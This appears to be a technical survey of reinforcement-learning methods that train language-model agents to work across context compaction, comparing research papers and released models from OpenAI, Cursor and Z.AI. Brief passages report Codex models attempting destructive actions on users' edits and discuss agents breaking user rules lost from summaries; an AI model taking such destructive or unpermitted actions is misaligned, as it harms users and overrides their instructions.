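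The quality of the summarizer mattered just as much. On BrowseComp-zh, the smallest agent scored 8.2% without compaction and 6.9% with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model as the summarizer. Fine-tuning that summarizer raised the score to 13.7%, and training the agent as well raised it to 20.5%, a gain of 6.8 points from each step.

ReSum-GRPO took about 1.5 times as long to train as ordinary GRPO, because attempts that would have stopped when the context window filled up continued instead.

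### MemAgent and MEM1: memory that the model keeps rewriting

SUPO and ReSum compact only when the context window is nearly full. Two slightly earlier methods compact constantly, so the model works from a short memory throughout.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reading long documents. At each step, the model receives the question, its current memory of up to 1,024 tokens and the next 5,000-token chunk of the document. It writes a new memory that replaces the old one, and after the last chunk it answers from the question and the memory alone. The model controls what the memory contains, but it can't choose what to read next or go back. It is rewarded only for a correct final answer. Every memory update in an attempt shares the resulting advantage, which is the reward minus the group average.

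Yu and colleagues trained models with 8,000-token context windows on documents of about 60,000 tokens, then tested them on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model was 80.5% accurate on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% accurate on the longest documents. The same base model without the method fell from 75.0% at 7,000 tokens to 2.3% at 896,000. With chunks of 5,000 tokens, a training document needed about 12 memory updates and the longest test document about 700, a much larger increase than in SUPO's test.

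Reinforcement learning was essential to this result. Without it, the same memory procedure still improved on the base model alone, but accuracy fell sharply as documents grew longer. Yu and colleagues also tested whether repeated rewriting would erase early facts. They put one group of key facts at the start of the document and another at the end, and accuracy was no worse on average than with facts placed at random. However, the question stays in the input throughout, so the model can always use it to select relevant facts.

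*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents. At every turn, the model writes a new internal state that combines its notes with its reasoning about what to do next, and the harness then deletes the older turns. The model controls the entire content of its memory. The reward depends only on task success, measured by an exact match with the correct answer in question answering or by the score that a simulated shopping site returns.

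Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that each combined two questions, then tested it on tasks that combined up to 16. With 16 questions, it answered 1.97 correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for an untrained model twice its size that kept its full history. Its peak token use was 27% of the larger model's. The paper accurately reports a 3.5-fold improvement in correct answers, but the model still got about 14 of the 16 questions wrong, and its average was only slightly higher than the 1.87 it answered correctly with eight questions.

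Unlike SUPO, MEM1 joins all the turns of an attempt into one long sequence for training. A mask stops each token from drawing on text that the harness had deleted before the model wrote that token, so the model's probabilities match the ones it had during the attempt. Lu and colleagues object that MEM1 must still train on the whole attempt as one sequence, so it is unclear whether it can handle attempts longer than the context window. SUPO avoids this problem by training on each segment separately.

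Training across a compaction boundary doesn't work if the model is too weak to reach the boundary and continue past it. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller agents with MEM1, training collapsed, so they could report results only for the 30-billion-parameter agent. *ACM* (2026) reports that the benefit of managing context becomes measurable only once a model can sustain long runs on hard tasks.

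### Letting the model choose what to compact

In the methods so far, a fixed rule decides when compaction happens and how much of the history it covers. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) lets the model decide where a compaction boundary falls. The model can open a branch for a subtask, such as finding where a program handles logins. When it finishes the subtask, a short account of the outcome replaces the intermediate steps in its context. This can happen long before the window is full.

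The training algorithm, FoldGRPO, trains on the main line of work and all the branches together, using the folded context the model had at each point. In addition to the reward for the final result, it gives a token-level process reward that guides how the model opens and closes branches. The later conference version, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, renames the algorithm FoldPO and describes the aim of these rewards as good task decomposition and context management. When SUPO was trained without its mask and rewarded only for the final result, the model gradually stopped using summaries, which suggests why a separate reward could help.

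*AgentFold* (2025) makes compaction part of every response. The agent's context contains the user's question, a set of summaries of earlier work and the latest step in full. In each response, the model reasons, states how to fold its earlier history, explains its next move and calls a tool. Training on these responses therefore teaches folding and acting together. Summaries can cover different amounts of work, so the model can keep one important step separate and merge a long series of failed searches into a few lines. *ACM* describes each fold as a structured record of what the agent explored, what it concluded and what remains open. AgentFold's contribution is this way of organizing the context, more than a new way of assigning reward.

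Context editing can also be part of training. In *ECHO* (2026), the model selects up to eight earlier turns to keep at the boundary, rather than writing a summary, and the harness automatically adds the latest three. The record of the model's selections lets the training algorithm direct credit to the turns that a successful attempt carried forward. A summary provides no such record because it blends many turns into new text.

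### Giving the summary its own reward

Several later papers try to fix the weakness shown by the three-segment example, where good searches and a bad summary received the same penalty. *Self-Credit* (2026) calls SUPO's approach uniform credit and proposes assigning credit turn by turn.

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, object to treating a summary as an ordinary action. A summary determines what is in the agent's input from then on, so the inputs the model learns from change as its summaries change during training. They argue that this violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning. That seems too strong as a criticism of SUPO, because any agent's actions affect what it encounters next, and SUPO's derivation allows for this. The practical concern is more convincing. One search adds a few thousand tokens to the context, whereas a summary replaces almost all of it, so a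 small change in how the model summarizes can alter every later step.

Shao and colleagues' method separates the learning signals for summaries and actions so that the far more numerous action tokens don't outweigh the summary tokens. In the example, summaries made up only 1,600 of the 15,800 tokens in the update. A penalty keeps the model's behavior with the folded context close to its behavior with the full context. The method also trains on only some of the segments to save computation, and Shao and colleagues report a 5.19-fold speedup.

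Jiang and colleagues reward the summary directly during training, using the divergence measure described earlier. A summary gets a higher reward when the agent behaves much as it would have with the full history. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on task success alone. In the example, the agent with its full history would probably have followed up on the article it had just opened, while the agent with the summary searched elsewhere. The first summary would then have received a low reward, even if the agent had later found the article again by luck.

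## Which released models are trained this way?

OpenAI and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, say they trained some of their released models to work across compaction boundaries. Li and colleagues say the same about GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Only Cursor explains in any detail how it trained the model it released.

| Model | Claim about training | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
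|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "Natively trained" to work across several context windows | OpenAI | The reward, and whether training changed the summaries |
| GPT-5.4 | "Trained to support compaction" | OpenAI | What the training consisted of |
| Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 | Rollouts include the model's own summaries, and the final reward covers them | Cursor | How much of each model's improvement this explains |
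| GLM-5.2 | The training pipeline uses CompactionRL | The method's developers, three of whom were interns at Z.AI | The settings for a model of this size |

A compaction feature is not evidence that a model was trained across compaction boundaries. For example, we can't tell from Anthropic's compaction documentation whether Claude models learned to work from summaries during training.

### OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successors

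OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its coding agent Codex, in November 2025. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls it "our first model natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in one task and that it worked for more than 24 hours on some internal tests.

The launch page doesn't describe the training, including the reward, the number of boundaries per rollout, and whether training updated the summaries as well as the work between them. "Natively trained" could describe SUPO, the second stage of ReSum, or even supervised training on examples of compacted sessions. Reinforcement learning seems most likely because OpenAI used it for other parts of this model's behavior, but that is an inference.

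OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes one of those other parts. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a run, so during reinforcement learning it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This rewards conduct, whereas the research methods described earlier mostly reward task success. OpenAI's description of this training doesn't mention compaction, but if some of the rollouts crossed a compaction boundary, the model also practiced respecting edits that it knew about only from a summary.

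The launch scores don't show how much native training contributed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max outscored GPT-5.1-Codex on SWE-bench Verified (77.9% to 73.7%) and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks (58.1% to 52.8%). But OpenAI ran the new model with compaction on and at a higher reasoning setting, and built it on an updated base model. Isolating the effect of the training would require testing a similar model that had compaction but wasn't trained to use it.

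OpenAI made the next explicit statement when it launched GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and 9to5Mac (2026) quoted it that day. OpenAI repeats it in a developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, which describes GPT-5.4 as the "first mainline model trained to support compaction". "Mainline" appears to mean OpenAI's general-purpose models, as opposed to the specialized Codex ones. The wording implies that GPT-5.2, the previous general-purpose model in the guide's comparison, had no such training. It is also vaguer than the earlier claim, since a model could "support" compaction by learning to write summaries, to continue from them, or both.

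OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 for compaction, so its steady scores in Salle and colleagues' experiments are not evidence that a strong model handles compaction well without such training. The training may have carried over to OpenCode, a harness that OpenAI doesn't control, although general ability could also explain the scores.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.3-Codex was trained across compaction boundaries. It belongs to the same Codex line as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it seems likely that OpenAI kept training that line this way. But its PaperBench score fell sharply at the lowest compaction trigger. If it was trained this way, the training did not protect it from frequent compaction in a third-party harness. If it wasn't, the drop is what critics of adding compaction to models not trained for it would expect.

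When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced another way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental mechanism that lets the agent keep notes across context windows instead of relying only on compaction. The agent can also search earlier windows for old requirements, test results and tool outputs. It can therefore still find a rule that a summary omits, but only if it recognizes that it should search.

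OpenAI still lists compaction among the features for GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't establish that it trained the model with compaction. OpenAI presented such training as an advance in GPT-5.4, so it would be surprising if the company had dropped it.

### What OpenAI's compaction service returns

Developers can compact conversations with OpenAI's models in three ways. They can set a token threshold at which the server compacts automatically, add an item to a request to trigger compaction immediately, or send the whole conversation to a separate endpoint that returns a shorter version. OpenAI's guide uses a threshold of 200,000 tokens in its examples, and its code samples name models from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra.

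In each case, the result includes an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". OpenAI describes this item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can store it and send it back but cannot read it. Anthropic's service lets developers read the summary, even when a signature prevents changes. If an OpenAI-based agent breaks a user's rule after compaction, its developer can't inspect the item to find out whether the rule was missing or the model ignored it. Asking the model which rules apply would give only indirect evidence.

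Some of the conversation may stay readable after compaction. A sample response in OpenAI's reference documentation contains the user's original message in plain text, followed by the encrypted item. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes older documentation saying that the endpoint kept all the user's earlier messages word for word and replaced only the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning, so a rule that the user typed would always survive. The current guide says only that the compacted window "can also include retained items from the previous window".

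The older documentation also says that the encrypted item preserves the model's "latent understanding". That could mean something other than text, since researchers have experimented with storing context as vectors, but the phrase fits an encrypted text summary equally well.

The current guide is more exact about software settings than about instructions in plain language. After automatic compaction, the API restates the latest reasoning level and output format that the developer set during the conversation, and the encrypted item preserves any tools the developer added. With the other two methods, developers have to supply these settings and tools again. The guide has no equivalent procedure for a request such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". Whether that request survives depends on which messages are retained and what the encrypted item contains.

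A closed format may benefit native training. Developers choose when OpenAI's service compacts but can't rewrite its output, so OpenAI can keep the post-compaction state close to the one it used in training. That benefit disappears when a developer uses a different harness that writes its own summaries.

### Cursor: Composer 1.5 and Composer 2

Cursor has published the fullest account. Its Composer models are coding agents for its own editor, and it trains them with a procedure called self-summarization, which it introduced with Composer 1.5. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a loop of four steps:

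1. The model works from a prompt until the context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarize the current context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep in a scratch space, then writes the summary.
4. The model returns to step 1 with a condensed context. This contains the summary and some information about the state of the conversation, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

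The same loop runs in training and in use. In training, every token the model wrote in the chain, including those in the summaries, receives the final reward. This is essentially SUPO's approach, and it has the same weakness in assigning credit.

Cursor departs from SUPO in two ways. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The failed attempt in the earlier example would have an advantage of −0.375 instead of −0.77. Cursor leaves out the division because it would greatly magnify small differences in behavior when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

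Cursor also trains on attempts that exceed the maximum length, whereas SUPO masks them out of the update. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests and reports that self-summarization makes overlong attempts less common. If Composer rarely reached the limit, the penalty that discouraged summaries in SUPO's unmasked runs would seldom have applied.

Composer's reward also covers more than task success. It depends on whether the code is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, along with penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. A further penalty grows with the effort *x* that an attempt takes, a weighted combination of tokens, tool calls and turns:

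C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

The constants *k* and *q* control how quickly the curve flattens. For example, if *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort subtract 2 points, the next 5 subtract another 2, and the next 7 subtract another 2. Cursor chose this shape because a wasted step matters more on an easy task than on one that needs hundreds of tool calls.

This penalty should help correct bad summaries. If a summary leaves out a file that the agent then has to find again, the attempt takes more steps and gets a somewhat lower reward even when it succeeds. But extra steps lower the reward least late in a long attempt, where the penalty curve is flattest, and long attempts are the ones that involve compaction. The penalty also can't correct summaries that leave out a user's rule, because ignoring the rule may well save the agent effort.

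Cursor trains Composer 2 in an environment that closely imitates its product. It runs a copy of its production backend during training, so the model uses the same tools it will have in the editor. In some training environments, however, Cursor checks tool inputs more strictly or removes certain tools to influence the model's habits. Because Cursor controls the model, the harness and the summary prompt, it can make training resemble real use more closely than a company whose customers build their own harnesses can.

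Composer 2 also shows that a company can add native compaction training to a model it didn't create. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave it more pretraining on code, and then applied reinforcement learning with self-summaries. Other products built on Kimi K2.5 don't include the training Cursor added, so whether a model was trained with compaction depends on the version.

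### Cursor's comparison with a tuned prompt

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on difficult software tasks from CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark. They used compaction triggers of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens so that summaries would be frequent.

| | Tuned prompt | Self-summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the summary | Thousands of tokens, in nearly a dozen sections | Little more than "Please summarize the conversation" |
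| Average length of the compacted context or summary | More than 5,000 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
| Error from compaction | Baseline | 50% lower |

When the trained model writes a summary, it also reuses the computations stored for the conversation, so producing the summary takes less compute.

Cassano and Rush chart the benchmark scores but state only the relative improvement in the text, and they don't define "error from compaction". The phrase most naturally means the drop in score that compaction causes, compared with a run that keeps its full history. Suppose the model scored 50% with its full history and 44% with the tuned prompt. Halving the six-point loss would bring it to 47%. If the phrase instead meant all failed tasks, halving them would raise the score from 44% to 72%, which seems too high given that Composer 2 scored 61.3% on a later version of the benchmark.

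On the more natural reading, the importance of the 50% figure depends on how much harm compaction did originally. Halving the loss would matter a great deal if it was ten points, but would hardly be noticeable if it was one.

Cursor's technical report gives overall scores of 38.0% for Composer 1, 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2, with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. These scores show that Cursor's models improved, but not how much self-summarization contributed, because Composer 2 also had additional pretraining and a large amount of reinforcement learning beyond its practice with summaries.

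The comparison also depends on which model continued from the tuned prompt's summaries, which Cassano and Rush don't specify. If it was the trained Composer, it had practiced with its own short summaries and now had to work from long, structured ones. The unfamiliar format would then account for part of the tuned prompt's disadvantage, and the prompt might do better with a model that had never trained on summaries. Cassano and Rush's result is good evidence that a trained model can do well with much shorter summaries, but weaker evidence that training beats a good wrapper in general. Training doesn't always shorten summaries either, since those in Li and colleagues' experiments grew longer.

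Cassano and Rush illustrate self-summarization with a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which an agent must get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. An early version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. The published summary covers the goal, the code written so far, the errors already fixed and the main remaining problem, that the game had not yet produced an image.

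The summary also records that the agent had changed the processor simulator, but not that the user had supplied it for running the game. The user hadn't forbidden changes to the simulator, but an agent with only this summary couldn't tell that it was editing the user's file rather than its own. Cursor may avoid this problem by keeping the user's messages. Its technical report lists them as part of Composer 2's prompt, although Cassano and Rush don't name them among the contents of the condensed context.

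### Z.AI: GLM-5.2

The claim about GLM-5.2 comes from the CompactionRL abstract, where Li and colleagues write that the method is "deployed in the RL pipeline" for the model. Three of the five authors did the work as interns at Z.AI, so they were well placed to know. Their published results come from two smaller models and include no experiment with GLM-5.2 itself.

CompactionRL differs from SUPO and Cursor's method in how it assigns credit. Those two methods compare each attempt at a task with the average for a group of attempts, so they must wait for the slowest one, and compaction makes attempts vary more in length. The developers keep updating the model during the wait, so the finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated version. In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues instead make one attempt per task and use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second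 model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from the current input. The critic's estimate replaces the group average. It can reflect what a particular summary contains, whereas a group average is the same for every segment.

Splitting an attempt into segments creates a problem for this method. If the algorithm processes each segment separately and puts the final reward at its end, an early summary appears to lead directly to success or failure, even when thousands of tokens of work came in between. CompactionRL therefore multiplies each segment's advantage by

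(γλ)^N,

where *N* is the number of tokens that the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is a discount per token, slightly below 1. In the earlier three-segment example, the model wrote 9,000 more tokens after its first summary. With an illustrative discount of 0.9999, the final reward would count for about 41% of its full weight at the end of that summary. Without the correction, it would count in full. Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation, which they chose because an exact calculation would prevent them from processing segments in parallel.

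It is unclear how closely Z.AI followed the published settings. Li and colleagues trained models of 30 and 106 billion parameters with limits of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens and at most three compactions per attempt. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters and, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, accepts a million tokens of input. Z.AI could have trained it with a much lower limit, so we can't infer from the window size how often its rollouts reached a compaction boundary.

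Secondary accounts support the claim but don't fill in these details. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Z.AI moved from GRPO to PPO with a critic because it had split long attempts into pieces, which matches CompactionRL. However, the article lists the training methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, names single-rollout training "with compaction" among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3. This suggests Z.AI has continued the practice, though SemiAnalysis doesn't separate what Z.AI did for each model.

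## Does training across the boundary work better than adding compaction later?

For small open models with short context windows, training across compaction boundaries usually gives better task scores than adding compaction later. The difference is often only a few points, and the result depends heavily on the training method. CompactionRL (Li et al.) provides the most direct evidence because it tests both approaches on the same two models.

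### How CompactionRL assigns credit

CompactionRL compacts when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remain. The model writes a summary, then continues from the system prompt, the summary and its last two turns. Compaction removes the user's original request from the input, so the harness repeats it in the summarization prompt and the summary has to restate it. The reward depends only on whether the agent solved the task, and it applies to the summaries as well as the work between them.

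Li and colleagues correct for two side effects of splitting an attempt into segments. One is that heavily compacted attempts can have too much influence on the update. Suppose attempt A finishes in one segment of 6,000 tokens, while attempt B compacts three times, producing four segments of 6,000 tokens and three summaries of 1,000. If each segment and summary counted equally, B would have seven times as much influence as A, and a token in a summary would count six times as much as a token elsewhere. CompactionRL, like SUPO, gives every token the same weight. B then has 4.5 times as much influence as A, only because it has 4.5 times as many tokens.

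The other side effect is that an early summary gets too much credit for the final result. The discount (γλ)^N, where N is the number of later tokens, corrects this. With γλ = 0.9999 and 6,000 later tokens, the factor is about 0.55, so it would reduce a token's advantage from 0.40 within its own segment to 0.22 in the update.

In the experiments, γ was 1 and λ varied with length:

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 *l*),

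where *l* is the "response length". A λ of 0.9999 corresponds to a response of about 6,700 tokens. If *l* covers the whole attempt, the factor never falls below about 0.51, so even the first summary keeps half its credit. If *l* covers only one segment, the factor can fall much further.

### Results for the two models

Li and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters and a 64,000-token limit, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters and an 80,000-token limit. They trained one copy of each model with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an attempt ended when the context window filled up, and another with CompactionRL. All the training tasks were in software engineering. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB).

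| Training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE | Flash, TB | Air, SWE | Air, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No further training | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary RL | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary RL | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summaries left out of the update | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
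| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL has the highest score in every column. The effect of adding compaction after ordinary training is much less consistent. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered Flash's score from 52.5% to 48.2% but raised Air's from 58.3% to 62.5%. The pattern is the same on Terminal-Bench. With compaction on, Flash also did worse after ordinary training than before it, which suggests that training on uncompacted histories made it worse at continuing after compaction.

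The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ. Air is larger, but it also had a higher token limit, and the team had first fine-tuned it on attempts by a newer model, GLM-4.7. Two models are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

Flash's drop is surprising because an attempt without compaction ends when the window is full, so compaction should only give the agent more chances. One possible explanation is that an agent without compaction can run out of room after fixing the code and still pass, while an agent with compaction continues from a summary and may undo the fix. Compaction also starts 10,240 tokens before the limit, so it interrupts some agents that were about to finish.

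The size of CompactionRL's advantage depends on the baseline. The abstract reports gains of 5.5 and 6.7 points for Flash and 6.6 and 4.9 for Air over the original models with compaction, but these include the general benefit of reinforcement learning. The gains over ordinary RL with compaction exclude that benefit, and are 7.8 points on both benchmarks for Flash and 3.9 and 2.6 for Air. However, a developer who saw that compaction hurt Flash would turn it off. CompactionRL gains between 2.6 and 3.9 points on all four tests over the better result for each ordinarily trained model, with or without compaction. ReSum also used reinforcement learning on both sides of its comparison and found an average gain of 2.4 points.

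These differences are small relative to the size of the experiment. The SWE-bench scores come from a random 200 of the 500 tasks, so one point is two tasks. Each score is an average of three test runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.7 points. The standard deviations measure variation between repeated tests of one trained model, but not variation due to the choice of tasks or the training run. Li and colleagues repeated the CompactionRL training with two random seeds and report similar performance, but don't give the scores. The agreement across two models and two benchmarks is more convincing than any single gain.

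### The training method matters as much as the boundary

Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with SUPO and with versions of CompactionRL that lacked one of the two corrections. All scores below were measured with compaction on, and the row for ordinary RL repeats the earlier result.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
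| Ordinary RL | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without equal weight per token | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without the discount | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

None of the three weaker forms of native training clearly beats ordinary RL with compaction added later. Without equal weight per token, CompactionRL hardly improved on the original model. Training on compacted histories is therefore not enough by itself, and we can infer little about a model's performance from the label "natively trained" unless we also know how the developer assigned credit. The SUPO result may understate how well the method works, because a competing team implemented it.

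### Reading summaries and writing them

A natively trained model can get better at continuing from a summary or at writing one. The version of CompactionRL that leaves summaries out of the update separates these two effects. The model still trains on compacted histories, but the reward doesn't directly change how it summarizes. The table shows how many points each step added.

| Step | Flash, SWE | Flash, TB | Air, SWE | Air, TB |
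|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary RL to practice on compacted histories | +6.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| From there to training the summaries too | +1.5 | +7.8 | +1.9 | +4.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, learning to continue from summaries accounts for most of Flash's gain and about half of Air's. On Terminal-Bench, the whole gain came from learning to write summaries. Terminal-Bench is less similar than SWE-bench Verified to the software-engineering tasks used in training, so skill at writing summaries may transfer to new kinds of task better than skill at continuing from them. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two skills, because both use the same parameters. Summaries got shorter during training when the update excluded them and longer when it included them.

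Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 score the models' summaries on 79 tasks from 0 to 5. The average score was 3.52 after training with CompactionRL and 3.30 after ordinary RL. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement could be very small. Scores of 2 or below made up 11.9% of the total with CompactionRL, compared with 22.2% with ordinary RL, which suggests that CompactionRL mainly prevented bad summaries.

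In one example, the ordinarily trained model wrote a summary that gave an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and failed. The CompactionRL model's summary listed which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted it, so the agent could repair the file and finish.

Jiang and colleagues train both skills more directly. Besides rewarding summaries that preserve the agent's behavior, they adjust each token the agent writes after the boundary. The adjustment is

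log [π(token | full history) / π(token | compacted history)],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the token. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the full history and 0.3 with the summary, the adjustment is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more probable. The gains of 4.6 and 4.3 points reported earlier came on top of native training with task rewards alone, and the advantage was clearer when they cut the working limit from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens, which forces more frequent compaction. The choice of reward can thus matter about as much as the choice between native training and a wrapper.

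### Performance without compaction

A longer context window is an alternative to compaction. Li and colleagues trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air with ordinary RL and a 160,000-token window, which they considered long enough to hold a full attempt. They then tested each version with compaction at 80,000 tokens and with a single 160,000-token window.

| Training | SWE, compaction | SWE, long window | TB, compaction | TB, long window |
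|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 59.5% | 21.3% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary RL at 160,000 tokens | 62.8% | 64.0% | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 61.8% | 26.2% | 24.2% |

With compaction, the CompactionRL model beat the long-window model in either setting, even though its window was half as long. But it could use up to four windows, or 320,000 tokens in total, so the comparison doesn't show that compacted histories are better than full ones of the same length.

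The gains also don't reliably carry over when the model runs without compaction. In the long window, CompactionRL trailed ordinary RL by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, though it led by 2.1 on Terminal-Bench. In a single window of 80,000 tokens, it solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the original model's 57.8%. Much of what the model learned seems specific to working with compaction.

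When used with compaction, the model tolerated moderate changes. It still solved 63.0% of the SWE-bench tasks when the team lowered its limit from 80,000 to 32,000 tokens. Dropping the two recent turns from the post-compaction state made almost no difference. The team allowed at most three compactions in any test, so we can't tell from these results how the model would do after ten or twenty.

### Training a model to choose when to compact

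CompactionRL uses a fixed trigger, which can interrupt an agent in the middle of an investigation. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, a command for compacting its own history. The model could use it, for example, after finding the cause of a bug and before writing the fix. Without training, the model rarely used the command, even when the prompt explained when to do so.

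The team therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, supervise the agent on 379 coding tasks. When the agent compacted at a bad time, wrote a faulty summary or later ignored the summary, the stronger model replaced the agent's output with a corrected version, and the attempt continued from there. The team fine-tuned the agent on 1,052 corrected attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-PolyBench Verified, which contains software issues in several programming languages.

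| Version | Context limit | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full history | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed trigger, no training | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | 16,000 | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| Written guidance on when to compact (SelfCompact) | 256,000 | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, fine-tuning only | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, fine-tuning and RL | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

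In this independent test on another model, CompactionRL again beat compaction without training, by 3.9 and 1.2 points. AutoCompact did much better still, but the table doesn't show that this was because it chose when to compact. It also had a limit 16 times as long and learned from a stronger model's corrections. Most of its improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the experiment had no comparison with the same reinforcement learning but no compaction.

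A further test gives some idea of what such a version might have shown. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran the trained model with the harness set to ignore its requests to compact. This lowered the success rate by 19.9 points with a budget of $0.10 per task, because long histories make every call more expensive, but by only 1.9 points with a budget of $4.00. The full improvement over the original model was 9.2 points, so when money was not the constraint, roughly seven of those points seem to reflect better coding in general, while compaction mainly made the agent cheaper to run.

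*ContextPilot* goes further and gives the model 17 tools for managing its context, including tools to search it, take notes, delete old messages and summarize the history. The model has to learn when each is useful. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about long documents. The models had 32,000-token windows when they used the tools and 128,000 when they didn't, except for the largest, which had 256,000.

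| Model | No tools | Tools, no training | Tools, fine-tuned | Tools, fine-tuned and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 31.0% | 23.6% | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 27.6% | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.3% | 44.8% | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.6% | 87.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The three small models did worse with the tools before training and much better after it. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on examples from Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the table. That model improved by 6.6 points with no extra training, even though its window was an eighth as long. Training may therefore teach small models something that large ones can already work out from instructions.

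The reinforcement-learning stage also addresses the difficulty of judging a summary from the result of a single attempt. The algorithm restarts an attempt from points where the context changed a lot, runs several continuations, and credits the earlier actions with the average result. If three of four continuations succeed, the credit is 0.75. Averaging over *n* independent continuations divides the variance of the estimate by *n*. Qwen3-8B gained 3.6 points over fine-tuning with the full method and 1.1 points with ordinary GRPO.

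*ContextPilot* also compares several methods on web-search tasks, training every RL method on the same 1,000 questions. For a 7-billion-parameter search agent, average scores were 32.1% with compaction but no further training, 35.8% with RL but no context management, 36.3% with SUPO and 38.3% with ContextPilot. The methods ranked in the same order for an 8-billion-parameter agent, with scores of 45.1%, 47.9%, 49.1% and 50.1%. SUPO beat plain RL by 0.5 points on the smaller agent and 1.2 points on the larger one. The comparison leaves out plain RL with compaction added afterwards, which is the alternative most developers would consider. None of these tests involved coding.

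### Improving the summaries without training the agent

The strongest challenge to native training comes from Li and colleagues' own data, in which changing only the model that wrote the summaries helped the agent almost as much. Without further training, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. With native training, it solved 56.0%.

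A better summarizer can therefore achieve nearly the same result on this benchmark. But Qwen3.5-27B may also be better at programming than the agent, and its summaries could include a diagnosis the agent would not have reached alone. Swapping the summarizer is less useful to a developer whose agent is already the strongest model available.

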